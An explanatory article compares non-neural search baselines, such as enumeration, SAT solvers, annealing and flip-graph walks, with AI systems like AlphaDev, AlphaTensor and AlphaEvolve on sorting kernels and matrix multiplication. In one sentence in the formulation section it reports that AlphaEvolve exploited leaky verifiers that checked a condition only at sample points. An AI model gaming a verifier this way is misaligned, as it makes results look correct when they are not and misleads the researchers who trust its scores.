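# Search without neural networks as a test of AI capability claims

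## What is a search baseline, and what does it test?

A search baseline is a simpler search that researchers run on the same problem as an AI system, to see how much of the system's result it can reproduce. Without a qualifier, the term means a search with no neural network. Researchers need such baselines because AI systems now set records in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as shorter sorting programs, ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps, denser packings of circles, and chip layouts. Reports of these records tend to credit the neural network inside the system. But a record can have other causes, since people put the problem into a form that a computer can search, the laboratory used a lot of computing, and an exact checker threw out wrong answers. An ordinary search program can use the same form, computing and checker. If it gets nearly as far as the AI system, the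 network contributed little to the record.

### How a problem becomes a search

One standard packing problem is to place 26 circles of any size in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate answer is a list of 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. The *search space* is the set of all candidates that a search may try. A *verifier* is a program that checks or scores a candidate automatically. Here, a short program can check that each circle is inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap, then add up the radii. A search also needs a rule for choosing the next candidate, and search methods differ mainly in that rule.

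A problem's *formulation* is the choice of search space, verifier and starting point. People usually make this choice, even when an AI system does the searching. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, uses language models to rewrite programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how people work with AlphaEvolve, the user must supply a description of the problem, an initial program (typically a naive one) and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot alter. Google Cloud's customer guide, *Quantify the optimization target*, says a problem is not ready for the system until scores can be produced automatically.

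How a problem is formulated can greatly affect how easy it is to search. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another. The obvious verifier counts the contacts, which gives no credit for near misses. A verifier based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and more successful runs. They also saw AlphaEvolve exploit leaky verifiers, such as one that tested a condition only at sample points when the condition failed between them. The search space matters at least as much. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, widened the class of functions that a search could try on one problem from analysis. Every method they ran, simple or elaborate, then beat the previous best result from any of them.

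### Search without a neural network

*Enumerative search* tries candidates systematically, usually shortest first, while discarding duplicates and dead ends. The number of candidates grows quickly with length. With 20 possible instructions, there are 3.2 million programs of five instructions and about ten trillion of ten. Without guidance, even short programs can take many tries to find. In *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018), a search in random order needed an expected 400 million tries to find a five-instruction program, over 1,000 times as many as a guided random search. Good pruning can make exhaustive search practical. In *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a pruned search took under five hours on one 24-core processor to establish that no sorting network (a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps) for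 11 inputs has fewer than 35 steps.

A* search enumerates candidates using a priority queue. To find a shortest program, it adds the number of instructions in each partial program to an estimate of how many more it needs, then extends the one with the lowest total. A partial program with six instructions that needs at least four more scores 10. One with seven instructions that needs at least two more scores 9, so A* extends it first. As long as the estimate never exceeds the true number of remaining instructions, the first complete program to reach the front of the queue is a shortest one.

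A *SAT solver* decides whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a set of logical constraints. Sudoku can be written this way with 729 variables, one for each combination of cell and digit, and rules such as "this cell does not hold both a 3 and a 7". Constraint solvers work in a similar way but allow variables with more than two values, so Sudoku needs only 81. *The SAT+CAS Method for Combinatorial Search with Applications to Best Matrices* (2019) mentions Sudoku and the formal verification of hardware as uses of SAT solving. To solve a hard problem, one can pick a variable, treat "yes" and "no" as separate cases, and keep splitting until each case is easy. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) used this method to test whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5,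 are all the same colour. The solver split the problem into a million cases, and those into billions of smaller ones, and found that no such colouring exists.

*Global optimization solvers* are general software for finding the best solution to a mathematical model, and they can also bound how much better any solution could be. In the packing problem, a solver might split the search space by whether the first circle lies in the left or right half of the square. For each part, it replaces the no-overlap rules with looser ones that it can solve exactly, which gives an upper limit on the sum of radii in that part. If the limit is 2.5 and the solver already has a packing with a sum of 2.6, it drops that part. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) reports numerous new best packings from running models of this kind on two unmodified solvers,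 SCIP and FICO Xpress. A typical run spent 5,000 seconds on local optimization from random starting points and up to 10,000 seconds on the global search. Proofs of optimality for circles of varying size exist only in trivial cases, so on this problem the solvers were mainly useful for finding good packings.

*Simulated annealing* modifies a simpler method, hill climbing. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate hill climbing with the search for a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four. The search starts from a random network, adds or removes a link, keeps the change if the score rises, and stops when no small change helps. It often stops at a mediocre answer. Annealing can avoid this by sometimes accepting a worse candidate. It accepts a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the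 run, so a given loss becomes less likely to be accepted over time. For a loss of 2, the probability is exp(−0.5), or about 61%, at temperature 4, and exp(−4), or about 1.8%, at temperature 0.5.

*Evolutionary algorithms* keep a population of candidates. They alter some at random (mutation), combine others (crossover) and use the better-scoring ones to produce the next round. In the network problem, a child might take some of its links from one parent and the rest from another. When the candidates are programs, the technique is called genetic programming. *Random sampling* draws candidates independently and keeps the best. If one candidate in 1,000 is good enough, 3,000 draws have about a 95% chance of finding one. Random sampling is therefore a serious competitor when good answers are not too rare and the verifier is fast.

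An exhaustive method that runs to completion, whether enumeration, a SAT solver or a global solver, can prove that nothing better exists in its search space. Annealing, evolution and random sampling return only the best candidate they find.

### Where a neural network enters

A network can do different jobs in a search. As a proposer, it replaces the random generator and suggests candidates that resemble promising ones. As a filter, it quickly predicts each candidate's score, so that the slow verifier runs only on the few with the best predictions. As a guide to a tree search, where each branch adds a step to an unfinished candidate, it estimates which step to try next and how well the candidate is likely to turn out. A system can combine these jobs. AlphaDev, DeepMind's system for finding shorter and faster sorting programs (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered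 using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023), used a network both to guide a tree search and to predict running times, so it measured the actual speed of fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

In *code evolution* the network writes programs. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, describes the loop. The system picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. A language model proposes an edit, the verifier runs and scores the edited program, and the system adds the result to the database. Better programs are more likely to be used in later rounds, though the database also preserves some variety. *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, an essay by an academic in evolutionary computation, describes this as genetic programming with a language model doing the mutation. The practical difference is that random edits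 to code mostly produce programs that do not work, while a language model usually returns valid code and draws on knowledge of the problem.

An evolved program can either build an answer directly or search for one. Georgiev and colleagues used search programs as their standard mode when they wanted good constructions and did not mind how the programs worked. Each evolved program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best construction so far, so one slow call to the language model can start a conventional search through millions of candidates. They adopted this mode because the brute-force advantage of traditional methods is otherwise hard to overcome when candidates can be scored quickly. This matters for baselines because much of the searching inside such a system is not neural; the network chooses and adapts the search. Berthold and colleagues give an example from OpenEvolve,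 an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, in which the language model settled on calling a standard local optimizer from a widely used Python library.

### Three comparisons under one name

A claim that a system "beats the baseline" can refer to any of three comparisons, and they answer different questions.

A comparison with a method that uses no neural network tests whether the problem needed machine learning. Annealing, a SAT solver or a global solver is given the same formulation of the problem as the AI system and, ideally, a *matched budget*, meaning the same computing time, money or number of evaluations. This comparison bears most directly on claims about what neural networks can do, but papers on AI systems often omit it.

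Comparing a system with a baseline that uses the same network without the elaborate loop tests whether the loop improves results. Gideoni and colleagues built two such baselines. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random handful of earlier programs that ran successfully, with no preference for high-scoring ones, and asks for more. Both beat the code evolution system ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten heuristic design problems. In ten machine-learning competitions, the version with earlier programs in the prompt beat the purpose-built system AIDE on six, while independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. These results are not evidence against the language model, because it wrote every program in both baselines.

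Novikov and colleagues, by contrast, found that evolution helped their own system. When they removed it and gave the model the same initial program every time, results on matrix multiplication and a sphere-arrangement problem got clearly worse. The findings may differ because some problems need many successive improvements and others do not. Another possible reason is that Novikov's version without evolution never showed the model its earlier attempts, while the stronger of Gideoni's two baselines did.

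The third comparison, with the best earlier published result, shows whether the new answer is better than any published before. That may be all that matters to a mathematician who wants the answer, but it is a poor measure of the method, because the old record depends on how much effort people happened to put in. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did best on constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found for lack of time and effort. On such problems, any well-organized search might have set the record.

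### A worked example

Suppose the old record on some problem is 100, where higher is better, and an AI system reaches 110. Somebody then runs simulated annealing with the same verifier, search space, starting point and budget.

If annealing reaches 109, nine of the ten points did not require a network. They must have come from what the two runs shared, the formulation and the computing, or from nobody having tried hard before. The system itself contributed one point, and even that could be luck unless annealing consistently falls short in repeated runs. But the points may not be equally hard to gain. If 110 is the best possible score, the last point may be the one that everybody had struggled to reach.

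Suppose instead that annealing reaches 101. The common setup then accounts for one point, and the other nine come from something annealing lacks, which could be the network, the loop around it, or both. Running the same network with plain independent sampling would separate the two. If it reached 108, the network would account for seven of the nine points and the loop for two. A score of 101 also doesn't show that every search without a network would fail. Annealing moves in small steps, and a global solver or a better-tuned annealer might have reached 109 on the same problem.

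A non-neural method that matches the AI system therefore shows that the result did not require a neural network. A failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that this method, with this tuning and budget, was not enough. The case for the network grows stronger as more and better baselines fail.

*ForgeStencil* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the second outcome. It tests stencils, which are programs that update every point of a grid from its neighbours, on a graphics processor. With equal computing, an automatic tuner with no neural network made a plain program 1.06 and 1.28 times as fast on two test stencils. A language model that wrote the program once, with no feedback, reached only 0.87 and 0.85 times the plain program's speed. When the model rewrote the code after each measurement, it reached 2.29 and 2.73 times. Feedback evidently mattered a great deal. The network's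 contribution is harder to determine, because the tuner could only change launch settings for one fixed program, while the model could rewrite the program itself. Some of the gap therefore comes from the model's larger search space, and a baseline confined to a smaller space cannot be used to separate that effect from the effect of a better search method.

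## Did AlphaDev need a neural network to shorten sorting programs?

In June 2023 DeepMind announced that AlphaDev had found sorting programs faster than the ones engineers had refined over decades. In the announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) compared one of AlphaDev's tricks to "move 37", the odd-looking move that helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a Go champion. A search without a neural network is a good test of this result because a computer can check a short sorting program exactly. Ullrich and Hack (2024) ran such a search at Saarland University and described it in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*. On one ordinary computer, it found programs for sorting three, four and five numbers far faster than AlphaDev had. But they designed it specifically for sorting, and none of the general-purpose tools they tried found a program for more than three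 numbers.

### Why twelve instructions can become eleven

A program for sorting a long list usually splits it into smaller and smaller pieces. Once a piece contains only a few numbers, the program sorts it with a *sorting kernel*, a short program for a fixed number of values. One large sort runs its kernel many times, so removing one instruction can matter.

These sorting kernels avoid branches, the points where a program jumps to different code depending on the data. Processors predict which way a branch will go, and on random data they often predict wrongly and lose time. A *conditional move* avoids the jump by copying a value from one register (a storage slot inside the processor) to another only if the latest comparison had a certain result.

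The standard kernel for sorting three numbers A, B and C compares B with C, then A with C, then A with B, swapping each pair if it is out of order. On x86 processors, each of these three steps takes four instructions, for a total of 12. The four instructions copy one value to a spare register, compare the pair, and make two conditional moves. Each step needs the copy because the first conditional move overwrites a value that the second still has to use.

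The copy in the last step is unnecessary. After the first step, B is no larger than C. The second step puts M, the smaller of A and C, in one register and leaves the original A in another. The last step has to put the smaller of M and B in first place. If M is smaller than B, it cannot be C, so it must be A, which is already in a register that can serve as the first output. Otherwise the first output is B, and a conditional move writes B over A. The kernel therefore never has to copy M, and 11 instructions are enough. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, prints the old kernel with the superfluous line marked and notes that it sorts correctly with or without it. DeepMind counts 17 and 18 instructions instead of 11 and 12 because its programs also load the three numbers from memory and store them again.

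### How AlphaDev searched

Mankowitz and colleagues turned the search into a single-player game. The player starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per turn. After each turn, a verifier runs the program on test inputs and gives a reward for correctly placed numbers, with a penalty for length or for measured running time. The game is hard because one wrong instruction can make an otherwise correct program incorrect.

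AlphaDev treats writing a program as a game and plays it with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network takes as input the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory, and outputs a probability for each possible next instruction and an estimate of the final reward. A tree search then explores continuations, first trying instructions with high probabilities and gradually shifting to those with high estimated rewards. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the instructions that the search visited most, so that later searches spend less time on poor ones. Training ran on up to 16 cores of Google's TPU chips, with up to 512 more processes playing games, and took at most two days.

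AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human program. For four numbers both had 28, and for five AlphaDev's had 42 and the human one 46. A variant that also learned from correct but imperfect example programs saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight. The largest savings were in programs that accept lists of varying length, which need branches. The one for up to five numbers had 63 instructions, compared with 115 in the human version.

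DeepMind compared AlphaDev with a *superoptimizer*, a program that searches for the shortest or fastest machine code that does a given job. STOKE, a well-known superoptimizer, makes random changes to a program and tends to keep those that improve it. DeepMind adapted this method to sorting, tuned it extensively, named it AlphaDev-S, and gave it at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev. AlphaDev-S never found a working sorting program when it started from an empty one, but when it started from a near-optimal program, it matched the length of AlphaDev's programs for sorting three, four and five numbers, using less computing power.

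This baseline had most of the answer at the start, so its success is weak evidence that the network was unnecessary. On variable-length programs, AlphaDev beat even a baseline with such a start. AlphaDev-S could only minimize length, because timing the program after every random change took too long. Length is a good guide to speed for kernels without branches, where Mankowitz and colleagues report correlations of 0.98 or more. For variable-length programs, the correlation falls to 0.65 when sorting up to three numbers, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five. AlphaDev had a network that predicted running time, which was useful for these programs.

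### The search without a network

Ullrich and Hack start with the numbers already in registers and leave out loading and storing, which every kernel needs. Each instruction is a copy, a comparison or one of two conditional moves, and names two registers. With n numbers and m spare registers, there are 4(n+m)² possible instructions and (4(n+m)²)^ℓ programs of length ℓ. For three numbers and one spare register, there are 64 possible instructions and 64¹¹, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, programs of length 11. Checking them all at a billion programs a second would take over 2,000 years. For four numbers and one spare register, there are 100 possible instructions and 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, programs of length 20.

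The search makes this manageable by tracking what a program does instead of which instructions it contains. A *state* is the register contents that a partial program produces on every ordering of the input. Each ordering is one row, so a state has 3! = 6 rows for three numbers and 4! = 24 rows for four. Testing the orderings of 1, 2, 3 is enough for three numbers because these instructions only compare and copy values, so they treat 10, 20, 30 the same way. A program is finished when every row is in order.

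The search repeatedly takes a promising state, adds an instruction, and decides whether to keep the result. Three of its rules save work without ever losing the shortest length:

- If two programs lead to the same state, the search keeps only one. Comparing registers 1 and 2 and then copying register 2 to register 3 has the same effect as doing it in the opposite order. Ullrich and Hack call this their most important way of pruning.
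- If any row has lost one of its numbers, the search drops the program, since no later instruction can bring the number back.
- The search computes beforehand how many instructions each single row would need on its own. It drops a program if any row needs more than the length limit still allows.

The search counts the distinct arrangements of the numbers that are still possible after each partial program, and first extends programs that leave few. Three numbers can start in six arrangements. Comparing and swapping the last two leaves three, the next step of the standard kernel leaves two, and the final step leaves only the sorted order. For three numbers, adding this count to a plain A* search cut the search time from 219 seconds to 1.7.

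The most powerful rule, the *cut*, discards a program if the same count is more than k times the lowest count among programs one instruction shorter. If k is 1.5 and the best program of seven instructions has four arrangements left, a program of eight instructions is kept with six arrangements but not with seven. A smaller k makes the search faster but more likely to lose optimal programs. For three numbers, 5,602 different programs of 11 instructions sort correctly. The search kept all of them with k = 2, 838 with k = 1.5 and 222 with k = 1. For four numbers, it took 763 seconds with k = 2, 82 seconds with k = 1.5 and 2.4 seconds with k = 1.

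A search with a risky cut cannot prove that no shorter program exists, so Ullrich and Hack switched the cut off and searched all programs of 19 instructions for four numbers. After two weeks, the search ended without finding one that sorts. The standard 20-instruction kernel, made of five compare-and-swap steps, is therefore as short as any that uses these four kinds of instruction. AlphaDev could not have done better than its tie at four numbers. DeepMind had run its own brute-force proof for three numbers, which took more than three days, and judged the method infeasible for four.

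### How the times compare

| Method | Hardware | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration, k = 1 | One computer with an eight-core processor | 97 ms | 2.4 s | 11 min |
| AlphaDev, reinforcement learning | Up to 16 TPU cores, plus up to 512 game-playing processes | 6 min | 30 min | about 1,050 min |
| AlphaDev-S, starting from a near-optimal program | At least AlphaDev's resources | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | about 345 min |

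The comparison is uneven. AlphaDev's code was not public, so Ullrich and Hack took its times from DeepMind's paper. AlphaDev had better hardware, which makes enumeration's result more impressive, but enumeration had an easier problem, because AlphaDev also had to work out the loading and storing. DeepMind estimated that a brute-force search for three numbers would cover about 10³² programs, about 10¹² times as many as in Ullrich and Hack's version.

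Enumeration's speed advantage also shrinks as the problem grows. It was about 3,700 times as fast as AlphaDev at three numbers, 740 times at four and 95 times at five. Enumeration visited 7,000 states at three numbers, compared with AlphaDev's 400,000, and 70,000 at four, compared with a million. At five, both visited about six million, but enumeration was still faster because updating a small table of numbers takes much less computation than running a neural network. At six numbers each state has 720 rows, and Ullrich and Hack found that checking them all soon becomes impractical, so there are no enumeration results to compare with AlphaDev's for six to eight numbers.

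AlphaDev may have the shorter program even for sorting five numbers. Ullrich and Hack give the optimal length as about 33 instructions. Adding five loads and five stores would make that about 43, while AlphaDev's shortest program has 42. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but a search with k = 1 could easily have pruned a program one instruction shorter.

### The tools that failed

Ullrich and Hack also gave the problem to a wide range of existing software. Starting from scratch, the superoptimizer STOKE found no correct program for sorting three numbers. Even when it started from a working program, it never reached the optimal length. DeepMind's tuned version of the same method reached it, so tuning may partly explain STOKE's failure.

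SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to things like whole numbers, took between 25 and 97 minutes to find a program that sorts three numbers, and two related tools found none. Planning software, which looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, took between 3.5 seconds and 11 minutes, and one widely used planner failed. Chuffed was the only one of the many constraint and integer-programming solvers to find a program. It took 247 seconds with a plain statement of the problem and 0.87 seconds after Ullrich and Hack reworded the goal and added two rules against useless comparisons. Some further rules that looked helpful slowed it down again.

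Ullrich and Hack then took every tool that had found a program for sorting three numbers and tried it on four, with a week of computing time and a machine with a terabyte of memory. None found a correct program. Among the searches without a neural network, only the one they had fitted to sorting could match AlphaDev. Fitting it required someone to notice, for example, that the number of remaining arrangements measures progress, which is the kind of thing AlphaDev's network had to learn by playing. Ullrich and Hack also had the advantage of knowing that a shorter kernel existed.

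Mankowitz and colleagues make the related argument that classical solvers need an expert to find an efficient formulation of each new problem. AlphaDev, with the same basic design, also produced a routine for decoding a common data format that was about three times as fast as the human version, and DeepMind reports a hashing function that is 30% faster for some input sizes. Ullrich and Hack did not attempt either task. But AlphaDev had expert help too, since its designers required it to use registers in a fixed order, read each memory location only once and never make two comparisons in a row.

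### Fewer instructions and faster programs

DeepMind's headline figures were speedups of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. They come from LLVM's C++ library, which replaced its kernels for sorting three, four and five numbers with DeepMind's. The network contributed little to the 70% speedup. The old kernels had branches, and the new ones use conditional moves instead. When Marco Gelmi of DeepMind submitted the change as *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022), a maintainer of the library said the improvement basically came from this difference.

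DeepMind's own measurements support the maintainer. The new kernel for four numbers is the ordinary one with five compare-and-swap steps and contains no discovery by AlphaDev. It cut running time by 57% to 75%, depending on the processor and type of number. The kernel for three numbers, which uses AlphaDev's trick, cut running time by 49% to 67%, and its reduction was smaller than the four-number kernel's in all nine combinations of processor and number type tested. A later version of LLVM's source code still contains the trick in the kernels for three and five numbers.

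How much a kernel helps also depends on the program around it. Justine's own sorting program ran 7% faster without the kernels. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, found that a quicksort with AlphaDev's kernels ran 1.5 times as fast as the classical version on already sorted lists of 10,000 items. On random lists of that size and larger, their merge sort with such kernels was faster than the classical and improved quicksorts.

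People soon found shorter programs outside AlphaDev's search space. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two that sort three numbers in fewer than the 17 instructions DeepMind had said were necessary. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop to save space. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It uses arithmetic instructions to turn the three comparisons into a single number, then uses a small table to look up where each value belongs. DeepMind's claim does hold for programs built only from moves, comparisons and conditional moves, as Ullrich and Hack confirmed. Neri also timed a plain C++ version, which compiles to 18 instructions, and found it 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's program.

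Mimicry's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023) takes this further by treating sorting as working out each number's final position and then moving all the numbers at once, with instructions that handle several values together. Its programs have 9 instructions for three numbers and 12 for four. The four-number program took 1.09 nanoseconds on average across four processors, compared with 2.62 for AlphaDev's. Mimicry used its own search software and describes its tooling as AI-based, so this is not a clean baseline without a neural network. But it is good evidence that choosing a better search space can help more than improving the search method.

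Ullrich and Hack timed these programs against their own. For three numbers, they ran all 5,602 of their kernels. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9, although all have the same length. AlphaDev's took 6.7, Neri's 7.1 and Mimicry's 8.0, while a hand-written program with ordinary swaps took 6.6. The order changed when they put the kernels inside a complete sorting program. In mergesort, Neri's was fastest at 1,220 milliseconds, while the best enumerated kernel took 1,223 and AlphaDev's took 1,297. Differences this small depend on the test, and picking the fastest of thousands of enumerated kernels on the same test gives them an advantage.

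Later work on sorting has used searches with and without machine learning. A sorting network's depth is the number of rounds it needs if steps that do not interfere run at the same time. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) lowered the best known depth for 27 and 28 inputs from 14 to 13 with no learned component. The search considered only mirror-symmetric designs and built the sixth round one comparison at a time, keeping a few of the best candidates. Shellsort compares items that are far apart before it compares neighbours, and *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (2026) uses a learned model to propose changes to programs that generate the distances. The search scores each program by running it, so the model affects which programs are tried but not how they are scored.

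## Can random walks match AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve at multiplying small matrices?

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaEvolve (2025) set records for multiplying small matrices with the fewest multiplications. As with sorting, a computer can check exactly whether each algorithm is correct. Searches without a neural network have since beaten the AI systems on several sizes. Random walks through correct algorithms produced the current records for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices in arithmetic mod 2, though some of the walks started from algorithms that the AI systems had found. A conventional numerical solver also matched AlphaEvolve's most famous result, for 4×4 matrices, more than a year before AlphaEvolve found it.

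### Strassen's seven products

The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B takes eight multiplications. Each of the four entries of the result C is a sum of two products, such as c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven:

| Product | Combination of A | Combination of B | Goes into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ + b₂₂ | c₁₁ + c₂₂ |
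| 2 | a₂₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ | c₂₁ − c₂₂ |
| 3 | a₁₁ | b₁₂ − b₂₂ | c₁₂ + c₂₂ |
| 4 | a₂₂ | b₂₁ − b₁₁ | c₁₁ + c₂₁ |
| 5 | a₁₁ + a₁₂ | b₂₂ | c₁₂ − c₁₁ |
| 6 | a₂₁ − a₁₁ | b₁₁ + b₁₂ | c₂₂ |
| 7 | a₁₂ − a₂₂ | b₂₁ + b₂₂ | c₁₁ |

The last column lists the outputs that use each product, with a minus sign where the method subtracts it. For example, products 3 and 5 add up to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle two terms cancel, which leaves c₁₂.

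Each row is a *rank-one term*, written a⊗b⊗c, where a is a combination of entries of A, b is a combination of entries of B, and c lists the outputs. A *scheme* is a set of such terms that adds up to the correct matrix product. Its *rank* is the number of terms, which is also the number of multiplications. Rank doesn't include additions or multiplications by fixed numbers.

A lower rank matters because a program can apply a scheme recursively. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta, 2025) explains that the entries can be matrices instead of numbers because every product in the scheme keeps the A factor on the left and the B factor on the right. To multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices, a program cuts each into four blocks, forms seven block products, and computes each of those in the same way. After ten rounds, the blocks are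 single numbers. This takes 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications, compared with 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, for the standard method.

Applying a scheme that multiplies n×n matrices with r multiplications recursively to large N×N matrices takes work that grows as N to the power logₙ r. For Strassen's scheme this exponent is about 2.807, and two rounds of it multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. A 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications lowers the exponent to 2.792 and needs about 10% fewer multiplications for 1,024×1,024 matrices. The best known 3×3 scheme uses 23 multiplications, which gives an exponent of 2.854, and a 3×3 scheme would need 21 to beat Strassen. Methods for very large matrices have lower exponents. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint in which OpenAI gives a proof, part of it checked by computer,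 that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. But *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) notes that many methods with record exponents only help with astronomically large matrices, so small schemes still matter in practice.

### Records mod 2 and records in ordinary numbers

Many searches work mod 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so adding is the same as subtracting. This shrinks the search space, but a scheme that works mod 2 may fail for ordinary numbers.

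Researchers can often repair a scheme that is correct only mod 2 by Hensel lifting. They adjust the coefficients until the scheme is correct mod 4, then mod 8, mod 16 and so on, solving a system of linear equations at each step, and finally convert the coefficients to whole numbers or fractions. Kauers and Wood (2025) report in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* that this works for most of the schemes they find. Hensel lifting can never produce a fraction with an even denominator, because ½ has no counterpart mod 2, so a mod 2 search cannot find a scheme that needs halves.

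### How far SAT solvers got

A list of terms is a correct scheme if its coefficients satisfy the *Brent equations*, one for each choice of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. Seven products for 2×2 matrices give 64 equations in 84 unknowns, and 23 products for 3×3 matrices give 729 equations in 621 unknowns. Mod 2, each unknown is 0 or 1, so a SAT solver can work on the equations directly.

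Perminov (2026) reports in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* that SAT solvers find a seven-product scheme for 2×2 matrices in seconds, but that an exhaustive search for a 3×3 scheme with 23 products ran for days without finding one. In work published in 2019 and 2021, Heule and colleagues combined the solver with local search from random coefficients and found 17,376 different 3×3 schemes, all with 23 products, the same number as Laderman's 1976 scheme. Constraint programming has also produced schemes from scratch, but only for small formats.

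No 3×3 scheme with whole-number coefficients uses fewer than 23 multiplications. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves this limit for mod 2 schemes. Perminov (2026) notes in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3 × 3 Matrices* that the limit also applies to whole-number schemes, because reducing their coefficients mod 2 gives a mod 2 scheme. With fractions allowed, the minimum is known only to be between 21 and 23. AlphaEvolve also reached 23 and no lower, so 3×3 matrices do little to distinguish the methods.

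### AlphaTensor's game

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in October 2022, treats the search for a multiplication scheme as a single-player game. The board holds the part of the matrix product that the player has not yet accounted for. On each turn, the player subtracts a rank-one term from the board. When the board is empty, the subtracted terms form a correct scheme, and the number of turns is its rank.

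In the game for 4×4 matrices mod 2, each of a move's three factors can be any of 65,535 combinations of 16 entries, so there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible moves on every turn. AlphaTensor chose among them with a tree search guided by a neural network. Its best-known results, both mod 2, were rank 47 for 4×4 matrices (Strassen's method gives 49) and rank 96 for 5×5.

### Walking between correct schemes

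Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer replied soon afterwards with a search that uses no neural network. AlphaTensor builds a scheme from scratch and has no usable scheme until it finishes a game. Kauers and Moosbauer instead start from a scheme that is already correct, such as the standard method, and rewrite it in small steps that keep it correct. Their *flip graph* is a network whose points are the correct schemes for one matrix size and whose links are these rewrites.

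The basic rewrite is the *flip*. It applies to two terms with a factor in common:

a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗(b+b′)⊗c + a⊗b′⊗(c′−c)

Expanding the right-hand side gives a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ − a⊗b′⊗c. The second and fourth terms cancel, leaving the left-hand side. For example, in the standard method for 2×2 matrices, a₁₁b₁₁ is added to c₁₁ and a₁₁b₁₂ is added to c₁₂. After a flip, the method adds a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂) to c₁₁, then subtracts a₁₁b₁₂ from c₁₁, a product it still needs for c₁₂. The same rule applies when two terms share their b or c factor instead of a.

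A flip leaves the rank unchanged but alters the factors, so two terms may come to share two factors. A *reduction* then merges them and saves one multiplication, since a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b⊗c′ = a⊗b⊗(c+c′). The search makes random flips until it finds a reduction, takes it, and repeats.

A walk gets stuck at a scheme where no flip applies, such as Strassen's, in which no two of the seven products share a factor. To let walks escape such schemes, Arai and colleagues in 2024 added the *plus* move, which raises the rank by one. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that splits a term a′⊗b′⊗c′ into (a′−a)⊗b′⊗c′ and a⊗b′⊗c′, where a comes from another term. The second piece shares the factor a with that other term, which makes a flip possible.

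Medley and colleagues proved that, mod 2, flips and plus moves can turn any scheme S into any other scheme S′. Two identical terms cancel mod 2, so a walk can add two copies of S′ without changing the total. S and one copy of S′ both equal the matrix product, so they sum to zero and the walk can delete them, leaving the other copy of S′. A walk can therefore always reach the lowest possible rank in principle, but in practice the network of schemes is far too big to explore. Kauers and Wood say that success depends partly on luck and computing power, and more on where the search starts.

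A walk takes little computation. Every point it visits is a correct scheme, so the program never has to test a candidate, and mod 2 each factor in a scheme for small matrices fits into a single 64-bit number. Medley and colleagues' program makes over a billion steps a second on one graphics processor. Walking only among correct schemes probably explains much of the method's success, because it removes the hardest part of AlphaTensor's game, which is reducing the tensor to zero.

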